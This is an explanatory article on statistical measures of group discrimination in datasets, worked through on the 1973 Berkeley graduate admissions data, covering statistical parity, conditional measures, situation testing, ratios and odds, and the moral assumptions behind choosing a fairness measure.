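# Measuring group discrimination in datasets: the kinds of measure and how to choose one for a fairness goal

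## What a discrimination measure reads from a dataset

Discrimination measures are statistics that researchers, auditors and courts calculate from records of decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or university admission, to find out how differently groups fared. Some measure the size of a gap between groups, and others test whether chance could account for it. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) counts more than twenty measures in computer science alone and adds that none of them suits every case. Two measures can give opposite results on the same records, often because they use different parts of those records.

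### The table and its columns

A discrimination measure is a function that takes a whole table, with one row per person, and returns a number. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, write each row as a triple (x, y, z). The z is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or age on which unequal treatment is suspect. The y is the recorded outcome, often called the "label" in machine-learning papers, and is usually 1 for the result people want and 0 for the other. The x is everything else in the row, such as income, exam marks or the department someone applied to. The calculation uses only what is in the table, which is convenient but also causes most of the problems with these measures.

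A discrimination measure needs an outcome with some values that are better to receive than others. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls such an outcome polar. For example, getting a loan is better than being refused one, and paying 3% interest is better than paying 5%. She argues that if no result is better than another, there is no discrimination to measure.

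The condition is easy to forget because the score can be calculated whether or not it holds. The Bank Marketing dataset, a common test case in this field, records whether clients of a Portuguese bank took out a term deposit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, also from 2024, Duong and Conrad score it for discrimination by job and marital status and get 24% or 33%, depending on whether they combine the two attributes. But a term deposit is something the bank sells, so it is hard to see which clients were wronged.

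When the outcome is polar, its better value is called the favourable outcome, and the share of a group that received it is the group's base rate. The group with the higher base rate is called the advantaged group, and the other is called the disadvantaged group. These names describe the groups only within the dataset, not in history or society.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The best-known table of this kind covers graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The Graduate Division received about 15,000 applications, of which 12,763 were complete enough for a decision. Men submitted 8,442 of these and women 4,321. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) investigated whether applicants' sex had influenced the decisions.

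Their article covers 101 departments and prints campus-wide totals. Most later writers use a smaller extract, the six largest departments, with letters in place of the departments' names:

| Department | Men admitted | Men rejected | Men's rate | Women admitted | Women rejected | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 313 | 62.1% | 89 | 19 | 82.4% |
| B | 353 | 207 | 63.0% | 17 | 8 | 68.0% |
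| C | 120 | 205 | 36.9% | 202 | 391 | 34.1% |
| D | 138 | 279 | 33.1% | 131 | 244 | 34.9% |
| E | 53 | 138 | 27.7% | 94 | 299 | 23.9% |
| F | 22 | 351 | 5.9% | 24 | 317 | 7.0% |
| All six | 1,198 | 1,493 | 44.5% | 557 | 1,278 | 30.4% |

Every count here matches the University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*. The totals also match R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the help page for the copy included with the statistics language R. That page credits the data to the 1975 article. The applicant numbers and rounded rates match a table from Freedman, Pisani and Purves's textbook *Statistics*, reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*.

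Men are the advantaged group when the six departments are combined, by 14.2 percentage points, although women have the higher rate in four of them. The gap also depends on which rows the dataset includes. Across the whole campus it was 9.7 points, so limiting the data to the six largest departments widened it by about half before anyone applied a formula.

In its plain form, the extract has one row per applicant. The dsbox documentation's *ucbadmit* (2023) lists 4,526 rows and three columns: admission status, gender and department. The extract has no marks or test scores. Bickel and colleagues had no usable figures for these either, and saw "enormous practical difficulties" in getting them. They therefore assumed that men and women who applied in the same field were equally well qualified. Anyone who calculates a measure from the Berkeley table and treats the result as evidence about the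 admissions committees makes some version of that assumption.

### Recorded outcomes and predictions

Suppose someone trains a model on the Berkeley table to predict the decision on each applicant. The predictions form a fourth column with the same two values as the recorded decisions, so any formula that compares men's and women's admission rates works on either column. Žliobaitė lists both historical data and model predictions as things one can measure. Using the same formulas for both causes some confusion in the literature, because "statistical parity" (equal rates of favourable outcomes in every group) may refer to either column. Le Quy and colleagues, for instance, define it on predictions, even though their subject is datasets.

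Other measures need both predictions and recorded outcomes. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape*, sort the common measures by whether they need both. Statistical parity needs only the groups and one column of decisions, plus any other characteristics it adjusts for. Equalised odds requires a model's true positive and false positive rates to be the same in every group, so it also needs recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions.

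That second requirement causes difficulty when the recorded outcome is somebody's past decision. A model that reproduced every Berkeley admission decision of 1973 would make no errors for men or women, so it would satisfy equalised odds perfectly while admitting 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. If the committees had been unfair, the model would be unfair in the same way and still pass. Castelnovo and colleagues urge particular care for this reason when the record is, say, a loan officer's judgement. This is a good reason to examine the recorded outcomes first, using measures that do not assume they are correct. Examining them is also the only option where no model exists, as at Berkeley in 1973.

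### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination happens when someone treats a person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, for example when a landlord turns a tenant away for belonging to an ethnic minority. Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity, which excludes people who cannot see well enough to drive, whether or not the club has anything against them.

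Direct and indirect discrimination appear differently in a dataset. In a practice known as redlining, banks used to refuse loans to everyone living in certain neighbourhoods, whose residents were disproportionately non-white. Two neighbours of different races were both refused, so comparing near-identical people would reveal no discrimination, but loan approval rates would still differ widely between the races.

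At Berkeley, a committee that rejected a woman and admitted a man with an equivalent file would have discriminated directly. Indirect discrimination could have occurred without anyone looking at an applicant's sex, for example if the university gave few places to the departments that most women applied to. No column in the table shows whether the university could have justified dividing the places this way.

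### Four kinds of measure

Žliobaitė sorts the measures into four kinds, roughly in the order in which researchers took them up.

| Kind | What it gives | What it uses | Discrimination it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Whether chance could plausibly explain a gap | Group and outcome, sometimes other columns | Indirect |
| Absolute measures | The size of the gap | Group and outcome only | Indirect |
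| Conditional measures | The size of the gap that other characteristics leave unexplained | Group, outcome and those characteristics | Indirect |
| Structural measures | The share of people affected | All columns, person by person | Direct, in principle also indirect |

She intends them to complement each other. A test on a very large table can flag a tiny gap, and an absolute measure on a very small table can show a large gap that arose by chance. Absolute measures also treat everyone in the table as equally deserving, so she regards them as building blocks and advises against using them alone. Conditional measures instead allow for legitimate factors, which are characteristics that people accept as a reason for different outcomes. People with the same value of such a factor form a stratum. If department is the legitimate factor at Berkeley, the table has six strata.

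The labels in the last column depend on which characteristics the analyst holds fixed. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets the comparison within departments as an attempt to isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, excluding any effect through choice of department. On that interpretation, the measure is conditional in Žliobaitė's scheme but concerns something much closer to direct discrimination.

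Unlike the other three kinds, structural measures begin with individuals. One version is called situation testing. For each woman, the analyst finds the men and the women in the table who most resemble her, and subtracts those women's admission rate from those men's. If the difference reaches a threshold, she counts as a victim of discrimination. The measure is the share of women counted as victims.

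The Berkeley table is poorly suited to situation testing because department is the only attribute that distinguishes one woman from another. The people most similar to each woman are therefore all the applicants to her department. The measure is zero with a threshold of 5 percentage points and 54% with a threshold of 2 points, because the lower threshold counts every woman who applied to Department C or E. Situation testing needs a table with far more columns, and even then someone has to choose the threshold.

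### One general form

Most comparisons between groups start from the same quantity. Duong and Conrad write it as

P(E₁ | E₂, Z = i)

which is the probability of the favourable outcome E₁ among people who meet the condition E₂ and belong to group i of the protected attribute Z. They name this quantity "treatment", a generous word for what is only a rate. A fairness criterion is then the demand that the rate be the same for every pair of groups i and j:

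P(E₁ | E₂, Z = i) = P(E₁ | E₂, Z = j)

The choice of condition determines which criterion this is.

- If E₂ is everyone in the table, the result is statistical parity. For Berkeley the two sides are 0.445 for men and 0.304 for women, so the criterion fails.
- If E₂ is membership of a stratum, and the equation has to hold for each stratum in turn, the result is conditional statistical parity. Berkeley then has six equations. In the one for Department A the two sides are 0.621 for men and 0.824 for women.
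- If E₂ is a favourable recorded outcome and E₁ is a favourable prediction, the result is equality of opportunity, one half of equalised odds. This needs a model.

Real data almost never satisfy such an equation exactly, so Duong and Conrad take the absolute difference between the two sides as the disparity. The sign is also worth keeping, because the absolute difference doesn't show that women trail by 14.2 points overall but lead by 20.3 points in Department A.

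The analyst has to choose E₂, since the notation does not determine it. Bickel and colleagues chose departments because each department's faculty largely decided who got in. They could not have drawn that reason from the numbers, because it depends on how the university worked.

The same paper by Duong and Conrad also sorts measures by the number of protected attributes and the number of groups in each. The Berkeley example, with one attribute and two groups, is the simplest case in which a plain comparison is possible. If the table has no column for the protected attribute, discrimination can't be measured without further assumptions. An analyst can try to infer the group from other columns, but the guesses may be imprecise and introduce their own biases.

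If a dataset contains only one group, the analyst needs an outside standard. For example, if only the women's records from Berkeley had survived, the score would be 69.6 points against an ideal rate of 100%, one of the paper's options, though no university with limited places could meet that ideal. Against the rate for all applicants, 38.8%, the score would be 8.4 points, if that rate were known. With three or more groups, the analyst has to summarise several gaps in one number. With two or more attributes, the analyst also has to decide whether to look at combinations such as older women.

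### Disparity and cause

Bickel and colleagues distinguished "bias" from "discrimination", which people often use interchangeably. They used "bias" for a pattern of association between decision and sex that was too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" for decisions influenced by the applicant's sex when it was immaterial to the applicant's qualifications. A measure calculated from recorded outcomes can establish bias in this sense, but discrimination is a claim about why those outcomes occurred.

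A department can satisfy statistical parity even when sex affects every admission decision. For example, a hypothetical department tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Both groups have an admission rate of about one half, so the department satisfies statistical parity, apart from chance variation. Yet with the same coin toss, every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

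Bhadane and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for the Berkeley setting. They consider four definitions of a fair admissions process, one based on observed rates within departments and three based on causes. If no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and admission, all four definitions allow exactly the same set of possible data, so no calculation on the admissions table alone can distinguish them. Yet the coin-tossing department is fair under two of the definitions and unfair under the other two.

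That assumption may be false. In an exchange with Bickel published in 1977, the statistician William Kruskal objected to the 1975 analysis because comparing men and women within a department can mislead if some unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Preparation could be such a factor. Suppose that in 1973 only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to Department A, while men of all levels of preparation did. Then an 82% admission rate for those women might have been too low, and the department could have been holding them to a higher standard than the men.

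## Stating the fairness goal before picking a measure

Anyone measuring discrimination in the Berkeley table must first decide what fair admissions would look like, because that determines which formula to use. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, point out that researchers usually defend a measure by its mathematical properties and rarely explain its moral assumptions. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), such assumptions often stay implicit in both non-discrimination law and AI practice.

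### Four questions, in order

Answering four questions makes most of these assumptions explicit. The order of the questions matters because one answer can rule out some measures before the next question.

1. Does the recorded outcome show what people deserved, or only what somebody decided?
2. Should the decision accept differences in the groups' qualifications as they stand, or did past injustice produce differences that the decision should not pass on?
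3. Which factors may justify a difference in outcomes?
4. Is the aim to screen for practices that need justifying, or to prove a case?

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) distinguishes recorded outcomes that are ground truth from those that are a person's judgement. A reliable blood test for a disease gives a ground truth, but a hiring decision is a judgement, however hard the recruiter tried to be objective. Which kind a dataset contains depends on how it defines the outcome. Whether a college admitted an applicant is a judgement. The college can observe whether a student later graduated with high marks, but only for the students it admitted. For example, nobody can know how the 2,771 applicants rejected by the six Berkeley departments would have done there.

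The same survey describes a case in which a system's builders treated old judgements as truth. St George's Hospital Medical School built an automatic screening system from records of manual screening, in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers made more of these mistakes, so the system linked birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after their English had improved.

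Outcomes that look like plain facts can have a similar fault. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending, which officials usually know about only through arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crime, the records will show a difference in reoffending even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

People disagree most about the question of qualifications. The Berkeley data don't include applicants' marks, so choice of department has to serve as a proxy. An analyst who regards that choice as the applicants' own decision will compare men and women within departments. One who suspects that schools had steered girls away from the subjects with the most places will also look at the overall gap in admission rates.

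The size of a gap, and often its direction, depends on which factors are allowed to justify a difference. *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for Amazon's machine-learning service, gives the example of small business loans to two age groups. A lender could aim to give each group the same number of loans, but that assumes equal numbers of applicants. It could instead aim to approve the same share of applicants in each group, or the same share of qualified applicants. At Berkeley, the six departments admitted 641 more men than women. Comparing admission rates instead of numbers gives the 14.2-point gap, and comparing rates within each department reverses the gap in four of the six.

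The last question is how strong a conclusion the measure has to support. Someone who screens many practices can tolerate false alarms, because an alarm only leads to a request for an explanation. US regulators issued a rule of thumb for this kind of screening in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, a hiring practice deserves attention if one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of another's. The six Berkeley departments together would draw attention by this standard, since their ratio of admission rates is 0.68.

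Makhlouf and colleagues warn that outcome statistics often fail to show that a decision-maker used the protected attribute itself. They recommend measures built on a causal model for proving such claims.

### From goal to measure

The answers lead to one of six common goals.

| Goal | Measure | Result for the six Berkeley departments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of a benefit | Statistical parity | Men ahead by 14.2 points |
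| Equal treatment of people alike in legitimate respects | Conditional statistical parity | From women ahead by 20.3 points (Department A) to men ahead by 3.8 (Department E) |
| Flagging a practice for review | Impact ratio, with a significance test | 0.68, a gap too large to put down to chance |
| Enough data on each group | Class imbalance | 0.19 |
| Each person treated like comparable people | Situation testing; consistency | 0% or 54% of women, depending on the threshold; 0.61 |
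| Equal error rates | Equalised odds | Not measurable without a model's predictions |

Equal error rates are in the table only because people often bring that goal to a dataset.

### Enough data on each group

Class imbalance compares the sizes of two groups:

CI = (n_a − n_d) / (n_a + n_d)

Here n_a and n_d are the numbers of people in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The result lies between −1 and +1, and is zero when the groups are equally large. For Berkeley it is (2,691 − 1,835) / 4,526 = 0.19.

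Class imbalance is not strictly a discrimination measure, because its formula has no term for the outcome. It is useful as a warning that other scores may rest on too little data. The overall figure of 0.19 doesn't show where this is a problem. In Department B, with 560 men and 25 women, class imbalance is 0.91, and one more rejected woman would have lowered the women's admission rate by more than two points.

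Class imbalance is relative, so it can also alarm people needlessly. The whole campus had an imbalance of 0.32, higher than that of the six departments, but its records covered 4,321 women, which is ample for most purposes. It makes sense to report the group sizes next to the score.

### Each person treated like comparable people

Two measures start from individuals. The score that situation testing gives each member i of the disadvantaged group is:

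diff(i) = (favourable rate among the k most similar people in the advantaged group) − (favourable rate among the k most similar people in the disadvantaged group)

Besides the threshold, the analyst has to choose k and decide what "similar" means.

Consistency has a simpler formula, which Castelnovo and colleagues write as

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ | y_i − (average outcome of the k people most similar to i) |

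The sum runs over all n people in the table, and y_i is 1 if person i received a favourable outcome and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means everyone received the same outcome as the people most like them.

Situation testing selects similar people from each group, while consistency selects the nearest people from any group. Žliobaitė gives an extreme case of redlining in which consistency misses the discrimination entirely. In a segregated city, all the white residents live in one neighbourhood and all the non-white residents in another, and the dataset records only loan applicants' race and address. The bank lends to every white applicant and to no non-white applicant. Each applicant's nearest neighbours received the same decision as the applicant, so consistency is a perfect 1, even though the difference in approval rates is also 1, the maximum possible discrimination.

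Situation testing would give the opposite result here. The white applicants most similar to any non-white applicant all live across town and all got loans, so diff(i) is 1 for every non-white applicant, and the measure counts them all as victims. But even these white applicants are not close matches. Whether the result makes sense depends on whether address is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

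At Berkeley, where the nearest people are again the whole department, consistency is 0.61. This score measures how mixed the decisions were within departments, regardless of applicants' sex. If each department had admitted the same number of people but taken men first, the score would still be 0.61. Department A, which admitted 601 people and had 825 male applicants, would then have admitted no women.

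Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that comparing individuals raises the same moral questions as comparing groups. To compare individuals, an analyst has to define which people count as similar. An analyst who believes that members of one group had a harder time earning the same score can adjust for that in the definition, while one who believes the scores are accurate can use them unchanged. An analyst comparing groups also has to decide whether to make this adjustment.

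### Two worldviews

The goals of equal shares and of equal treatment within strata depend on beliefs about how the data came to look as they do. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker would like to judge (the construct space) from the evidence available (the observed space). A college might want students with grit, for example, but have only applicants' scores on a self-report grit questionnaire.

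Nobody can look into the construct space, so people have to assume something about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the evidence reflects the qualities accurately. Formally, for any two people p and q,

| distance between p and q in the construct space − distance between p and q in the observed space | ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Two equally able applicants then have nearly equal marks. The other assumption is "we're all equal", which means that the groups, taken as a whole, have similar abilities for the task whatever the evidence shows. Individuals may still differ a great deal.

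Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. They prove that fairness in this sense can be guaranteed under the assumption "what you see is what you get", but not without it. Guaranteeing that a procedure does not discriminate between groups requires the other assumption, "we're all equal".

Statistical parity fits the view that "we're all equal". If the men and women who applied to Berkeley were equally able overall, and only ability should count, the 14.2-point gap is a sign of unfairness somewhere. On the view that "what you see is what you get", the gap means little without knowing the applicants' qualifications.

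Conditional statistical parity mixes the two worldviews. Bickel and colleagues applied "we're all equal" to one department at a time by assuming equal qualifications within a field, but they accepted applicants' choice of department as given. An analyst who adjusts for a legitimate factor therefore needs to assume both that the groups are equal within each stratum and that the factor records something real and fair. If either assumption is false, equal rates within strata can hide discrimination.

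### The case for statistical parity, and two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues find that "we're all equal" conflates the claim that groups are born with equal potential with the claim that they have equal abilities now. Two things can separate the groups between birth and the decision. Upbringing, schooling and money affect how far people develop their potential, which the paper calls life's bias. Tests and records can then misreport the abilities people have, which it calls measurement bias.

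The distinction matters because a dataset can look the same under either kind of bias. Suppose loan records show women repaying less often than men. Binns offers two possible explanations. Lenders may have allowed men more delays, so men and women who were equally good at repaying ended up with different credit histories, which is measurement bias. Or the records may be correct and reflect life's bias, because women may be more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder.

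The natural moral case for statistical parity rests on the idea that people should not lose out because of things they are not responsible for, including errors in how others measure them and unjust circumstances. On this view, a decision-maker should aim for equal rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and the difference between them comes from measurement bias or unjust circumstances.

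The fairness goal depends largely on what "unjust" means. Philosophers called luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class does not influence them and that the arrangement does the most for the worst off. Others think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the practice is more common in some cultures and those children score higher on tests. People with these views can agree on the cause of a gap but disagree about whether to correct it.

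Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule fails in both directions. In their first counterexample, every group has the same natural risk of a severe disorder that begins before birth, but discrimination has forced one group into poor neighbourhoods near chemical factories, where pollution raises the risk. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with regular migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. The mistreated group will receive the therapy more often. This violates statistical parity but is justified, because equal rates would require either withholding the therapy from children who need it or giving migraines to children who would have been healthy. So past injustice is not enough to require equal rates.

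The second counterexample is a flood in which rescue drones save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in the suburbs. A system that maximises rescues might give city people ten times the chance of survival. Suppose one ethnic group lives mostly in the city and another mostly in the suburbs because of harmless preferences. No injustice has occurred, yet it seems wrong for one group to have almost no chance of rescue. The paper presents this example as less secure, since someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible will reject it. The paper's own position is a compromise between equal chances and the number saved.

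The therapy in the disorder example is unusual because it helps people who need it and harms everyone else, so it is not a favourable outcome in the sense that discrimination measures require. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many benefits are mixed in this way, since a place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student. That is true, but the Berkeley applicants had all asked for a place, so it is reasonable to treat admission as something they wanted. The disorder example is a stronger warning for datasets about medical treatment or social services, where a higher rate may mean greater need.

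In a later paper, *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz give a more practical version. They suggest that enforcing statistical parity may make sense if unjust circumstances caused the differences between groups and enforcing it at least does not harm the group that is already worse off. Both papers are about whether to impose equal rates on future decisions. Someone who is just measuring a dataset only has to decide whether a gap is a reason for concern.

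Critics also object that equal rates are easy to fake. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a decision-maker who selects carefully from one group and at random from the other to "make the numbers". Statistical parity would hold, but the people selected from the second group would probably do worse.

### Measures that preserve bias and measures that transform it

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a legal paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, sorts fairness measures by how they handle existing bias. A measure is bias preserving if a model that copies the recorded outcomes exactly will always pass it, as with equalised odds. Measures that such a model can fail are bias transforming, including statistical parity, which the model would fail at Berkeley.

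Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures. They read EU non-discrimination law as aiming both to stop ongoing discrimination and to change society and "level the playing field", and a measure that takes the existing situation as its standard cannot serve the second aim. Their recommendation is weaker for someone who trusts the recorded outcome, because a model that matches an accurate record of who repaid a loan is correct about every borrower.

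If a dataset has no model attached, only bias-transforming measures can reveal a disparity, because the others would compare the recorded decisions with themselves. Conditional statistical parity is bias-transforming, since a model that copied the recorded decisions would fail it in Department A. It can still leave past injustice in place, because it does not account for how applicants ended up in their departments.

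### Can a flowchart make the choice?

Several researchers and companies have published aids for choosing a measure. Makhlouf and colleagues list 13 criteria, such as whether a ground truth exists and whether a regulation sets a standard, and arrange them in a diagram. For each situation, the diagram shows which measures to recommend, which to avoid and which nobody should use, and it leaves the rest open. The researchers chose this format over an ordinary decision tree, in which each path ends in the one measure to use.

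The Berkeley admissions data are a fair test of their criteria because the outcome is a committee's judgement, which the analyst has reason to doubt, and department may explain part of the gap. In their summary table, they recommend both statistical parity and its conditional form when the outcome is doubtful. When a legitimate explanation exists, they recommend only the conditional form and include a warning about statistical parity.

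That is a sensible result, but the analyst has to make the hard judgment before consulting the table, by deciding whether choice of department is a legitimate explanation. That question is the main dispute about Berkeley. Makhlouf and colleagues write that checking their criteria does not usually take domain expertise, which is hard to believe in this case. Their guidance is also inconsistent for cases where someone suspects measurement bias. The discussion of the diagram recommends statistical parity, while the summary table marks it with a warning.

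Amazon's aid is a table with an example question for each of eight measures. For class imbalance, the question is whether a lack of data on people outside middle age could cause bias. The questions show beginners what each measure is for, but they are less help in choosing one, because four of the eight measures have practically the same question, about how far the distributions of loan outcomes differ between groups. The measures overlap even more when the outcome is yes or no. In the Berkeley data, the difference in favourable rates, the total variation distance (half the sum of the differences over all outcomes) and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure (the largest single difference) are all 14.2 percentage points.

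Some researchers doubt that any such aid can work. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes a gap between legal, technical and organisational ideas of fairness. Hertweck and Heitz think the philosophical literature is too undeveloped to supply concise rules. Makhlouf and colleagues warn against treating their own diagram as a strict rule, because some of its questions have no clear answer and it should never override the particulars of a case.

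The objection is right about the final choice, since no diagram can determine whether a past difference was unjust. It is less convincing against using a diagram to rule out measures. Under any theory of justice, error-based measures cannot test whether decisions are fair if they treat those same decisions as correct. An ordered set of questions also helps people find where they disagree. Two analysts who report different gaps for Berkeley may find that they disagree only about whether department is a legitimate factor, and can then argue about that.

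People often seem to skip the moral questions in practice. Hertweck and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and others that vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint, although regulators meant it as a rule of thumb. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) report hearing from colleagues and reviewers that societal considerations matter far less than mathematical correctness and are not a computer scientist's job. This evidence is anecdotal, and Bian and You strongly disagree with the view. A computer scientist who leaves those considerations out still has to pick a formula, and statistical parity and conditional statistical parity give different results for Berkeley.

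## Measuring the overall gap: differences, ratios and odds

Absolute measures, which ignore every possible reason for a gap, need only four counts when the protected attribute and the outcome each have two values. For the six Berkeley departments, those counts give three rates:

- p_a, the advantaged group's favourable rate: 1,198 / 2,691 = 0.445
- p_d, the disadvantaged group's favourable rate: 557 / 1,835 = 0.304
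- p, the favourable rate for everyone: 1,755 / 4,526 = 0.388

| Measure | Formula | Value if there is no gap | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | p_a − p_d | 0 | 0.142 |
| Impact ratio | p_d / p_a | 1 | 0.68 |
| Elift | p_d / p | 1 | 0.78 |
| Odds ratio | [p_a / (1 − p_a)] / [p_d / (1 − p_d)] | 1 | 1.84 |
| Normalised difference | (p_a − p_d) / largest possible gap | 0 | 0.22 |
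| Mutual information (normalised) | see below | 0 | 0.015 |
| Area under the curve | see below | 0.5 | 0.57 |

### Differences and ratios

The statistical parity difference is easy to convert into a number of people. If the departments had admitted women at the men's rate, 260 more women would have got in (0.142 × 1,835), provided there were places for them.

The impact ratio instead divides the women's admission rate by the men's, which gives 68%. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the ratio grew out of the US four-fifths rule for hiring and is now a convention across fairness research.

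Elift compares the rate for women with the rate for all applicants. It is closer to 1 than the impact ratio because women are 41% of the applicants, which brings the overall rate closer to theirs. The larger the disadvantaged group's share of the dataset, the closer elift gets to 1. If the disadvantaged group has half the advantaged group's rate, elift is 0.53 when the disadvantaged group makes up 10% of the dataset and 0.91 when it makes up 90%.

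Writers also disagree about which group's rate goes in the numerator. Žliobaitė's formula for elift uses the advantaged group's rate, which would give 1.15 for Berkeley. But her table of limits has elift falling to 0 under maximum discrimination, which is possible only if the disadvantaged group's rate is the numerator. Her formula and limits for the odds ratio conflict in the same way, so it helps to name the groups whenever quoting a ratio.

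### Odds

The odds of admission are the number admitted divided by the number rejected. They were 1,198 / 1,493 = 0.80 for men and 557 / 1,278 = 0.44 for women, which gives an odds ratio of 1.84. Men's odds of admission were therefore 84% higher, but men were only 47% more likely to be admitted, since the ratio of the admission rates is 0.445 / 0.304, or about 1.47. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates only when the outcome is rare. At rates of 2% and 1%, for example, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the ratio of rates is 2.

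Researchers use odds ratios mostly because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. In the Berkeley data, a regression of admission on sex alone gives men a coefficient of 0.61, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.61, or 1.84. The analyst can then add other variables to the same model.

### The largest possible gap

The largest gap in men's favour that the six departments could have produced was 65.2 points, not 100, so a gap of 14.2 points is less modest than it seems. The departments had only 1,755 places, and 2,691 men applied. If men had taken every place, 65.2% of the men and none of the women would have got in.

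Žliobaitė's *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) turns this thought experiment into a formula. Let α be the advantaged group's share of the dataset. There are two cases:

- If favourable outcomes are scarcer than members of the advantaged group (p < α), the advantaged group takes them all. Its rate is p / α and the other group's rate is 0, so the gap is p / α.
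- If there are enough for the whole advantaged group, its rate is 1 and everyone refused belongs to the disadvantaged group. That group's refusal rate, (1 − p) / (1 − α), is then the gap.

The case that applies always gives the smaller number, so

d_max = min( p / α, (1 − p) / (1 − α) )

For Berkeley, α is 0.595 and the two candidates for the maximum difference are 0.652 and 1.51. Using the smaller one, the normalised difference is 0.142 / 0.652 = 0.22. In Department A, where women are the advantaged group, they led by 20.3 points. They would have led by 40.2 points if the department had admitted every woman before any man, so the normalised difference is 0.51.

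Žliobaitė designed the normalised difference for comparing models. She tested it on the Adult dataset, US census records in which the favourable outcome is a high income. The share with a high income was 19.9 percentage points higher for men than for women in the data, and 18.3 points higher in the predictions of a logistic regression that had access to sex. By this simple difference the model looks slightly fairer than the data, but it also predicted high incomes for fewer people, 20.2% instead of 24.7%. The normalised difference rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

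### Mutual information and its relatives

Mutual information is the amount that knowing someone's group tells you about their outcome:

I = Σ p(z, y) × log₂ [ p(z, y) / ( p(z) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of group z and outcome y. For Berkeley it is 0.0149 bits. Dividing it by √(H(z) × H(y)), where H is the entropy (uncertainty) of a column, scales it to between 0 and 1 and gives 0.015. Knowing an applicant's sex removes about 1.5% of the uncertainty about the decision.

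The measure doesn't show which group is ahead. Department A has 0.0147 bits, almost the same as the six departments combined, although women lead in Department A and men lead overall. The measure also grows roughly with the square of the gap, so moderate gaps look tiny. Žliobaitė advises against it for both reasons.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists two similar measures for raw datasets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P_a(y) × ln [P_a(y) / P_d(y)], is 0.044 for Berkeley, or 0.042 with the groups swapped. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each group with the average of the two and gives 0.011. Neither shows which group was favoured or has an obvious meaning for someone who was refused a place.

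### When the difference and the ratio disagree

Suppose a scholarship goes to 2% of men and 1% of women, while a visa office renews 90% of men's visas and 72% of women's. Each case has equal numbers of men and women.

| | Scholarship | Visa renewal | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 1 point | 18 points | Visa renewal |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.80 | Scholarship |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 3.50 | Visa renewal |
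| Normalised difference | 0.33 | 0.47 | Visa renewal |

Each number is correct. For every 1,000 women in each case, 10 fewer get a scholarship than would at the men's rate, and 180 fewer get a renewal. But women are half as likely as men to get a scholarship, and only a fifth less likely to get a renewal.

In real results, the difference and the ratio can rank two gaps in opposite orders. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight AI models with questions about photographs of faces and counted the answers that reflected badly on the person. On healthcare questions, one model gave such answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a difference of 0.8 points and a ratio of 9. Another gave them for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a difference of 11.8 points and a ratio of 1.3. The paper reports both figures for each case, which seems right, but the ratio of 9 is fragile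 because the test set had only 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions of this kind, so 0.1% is about one answer.

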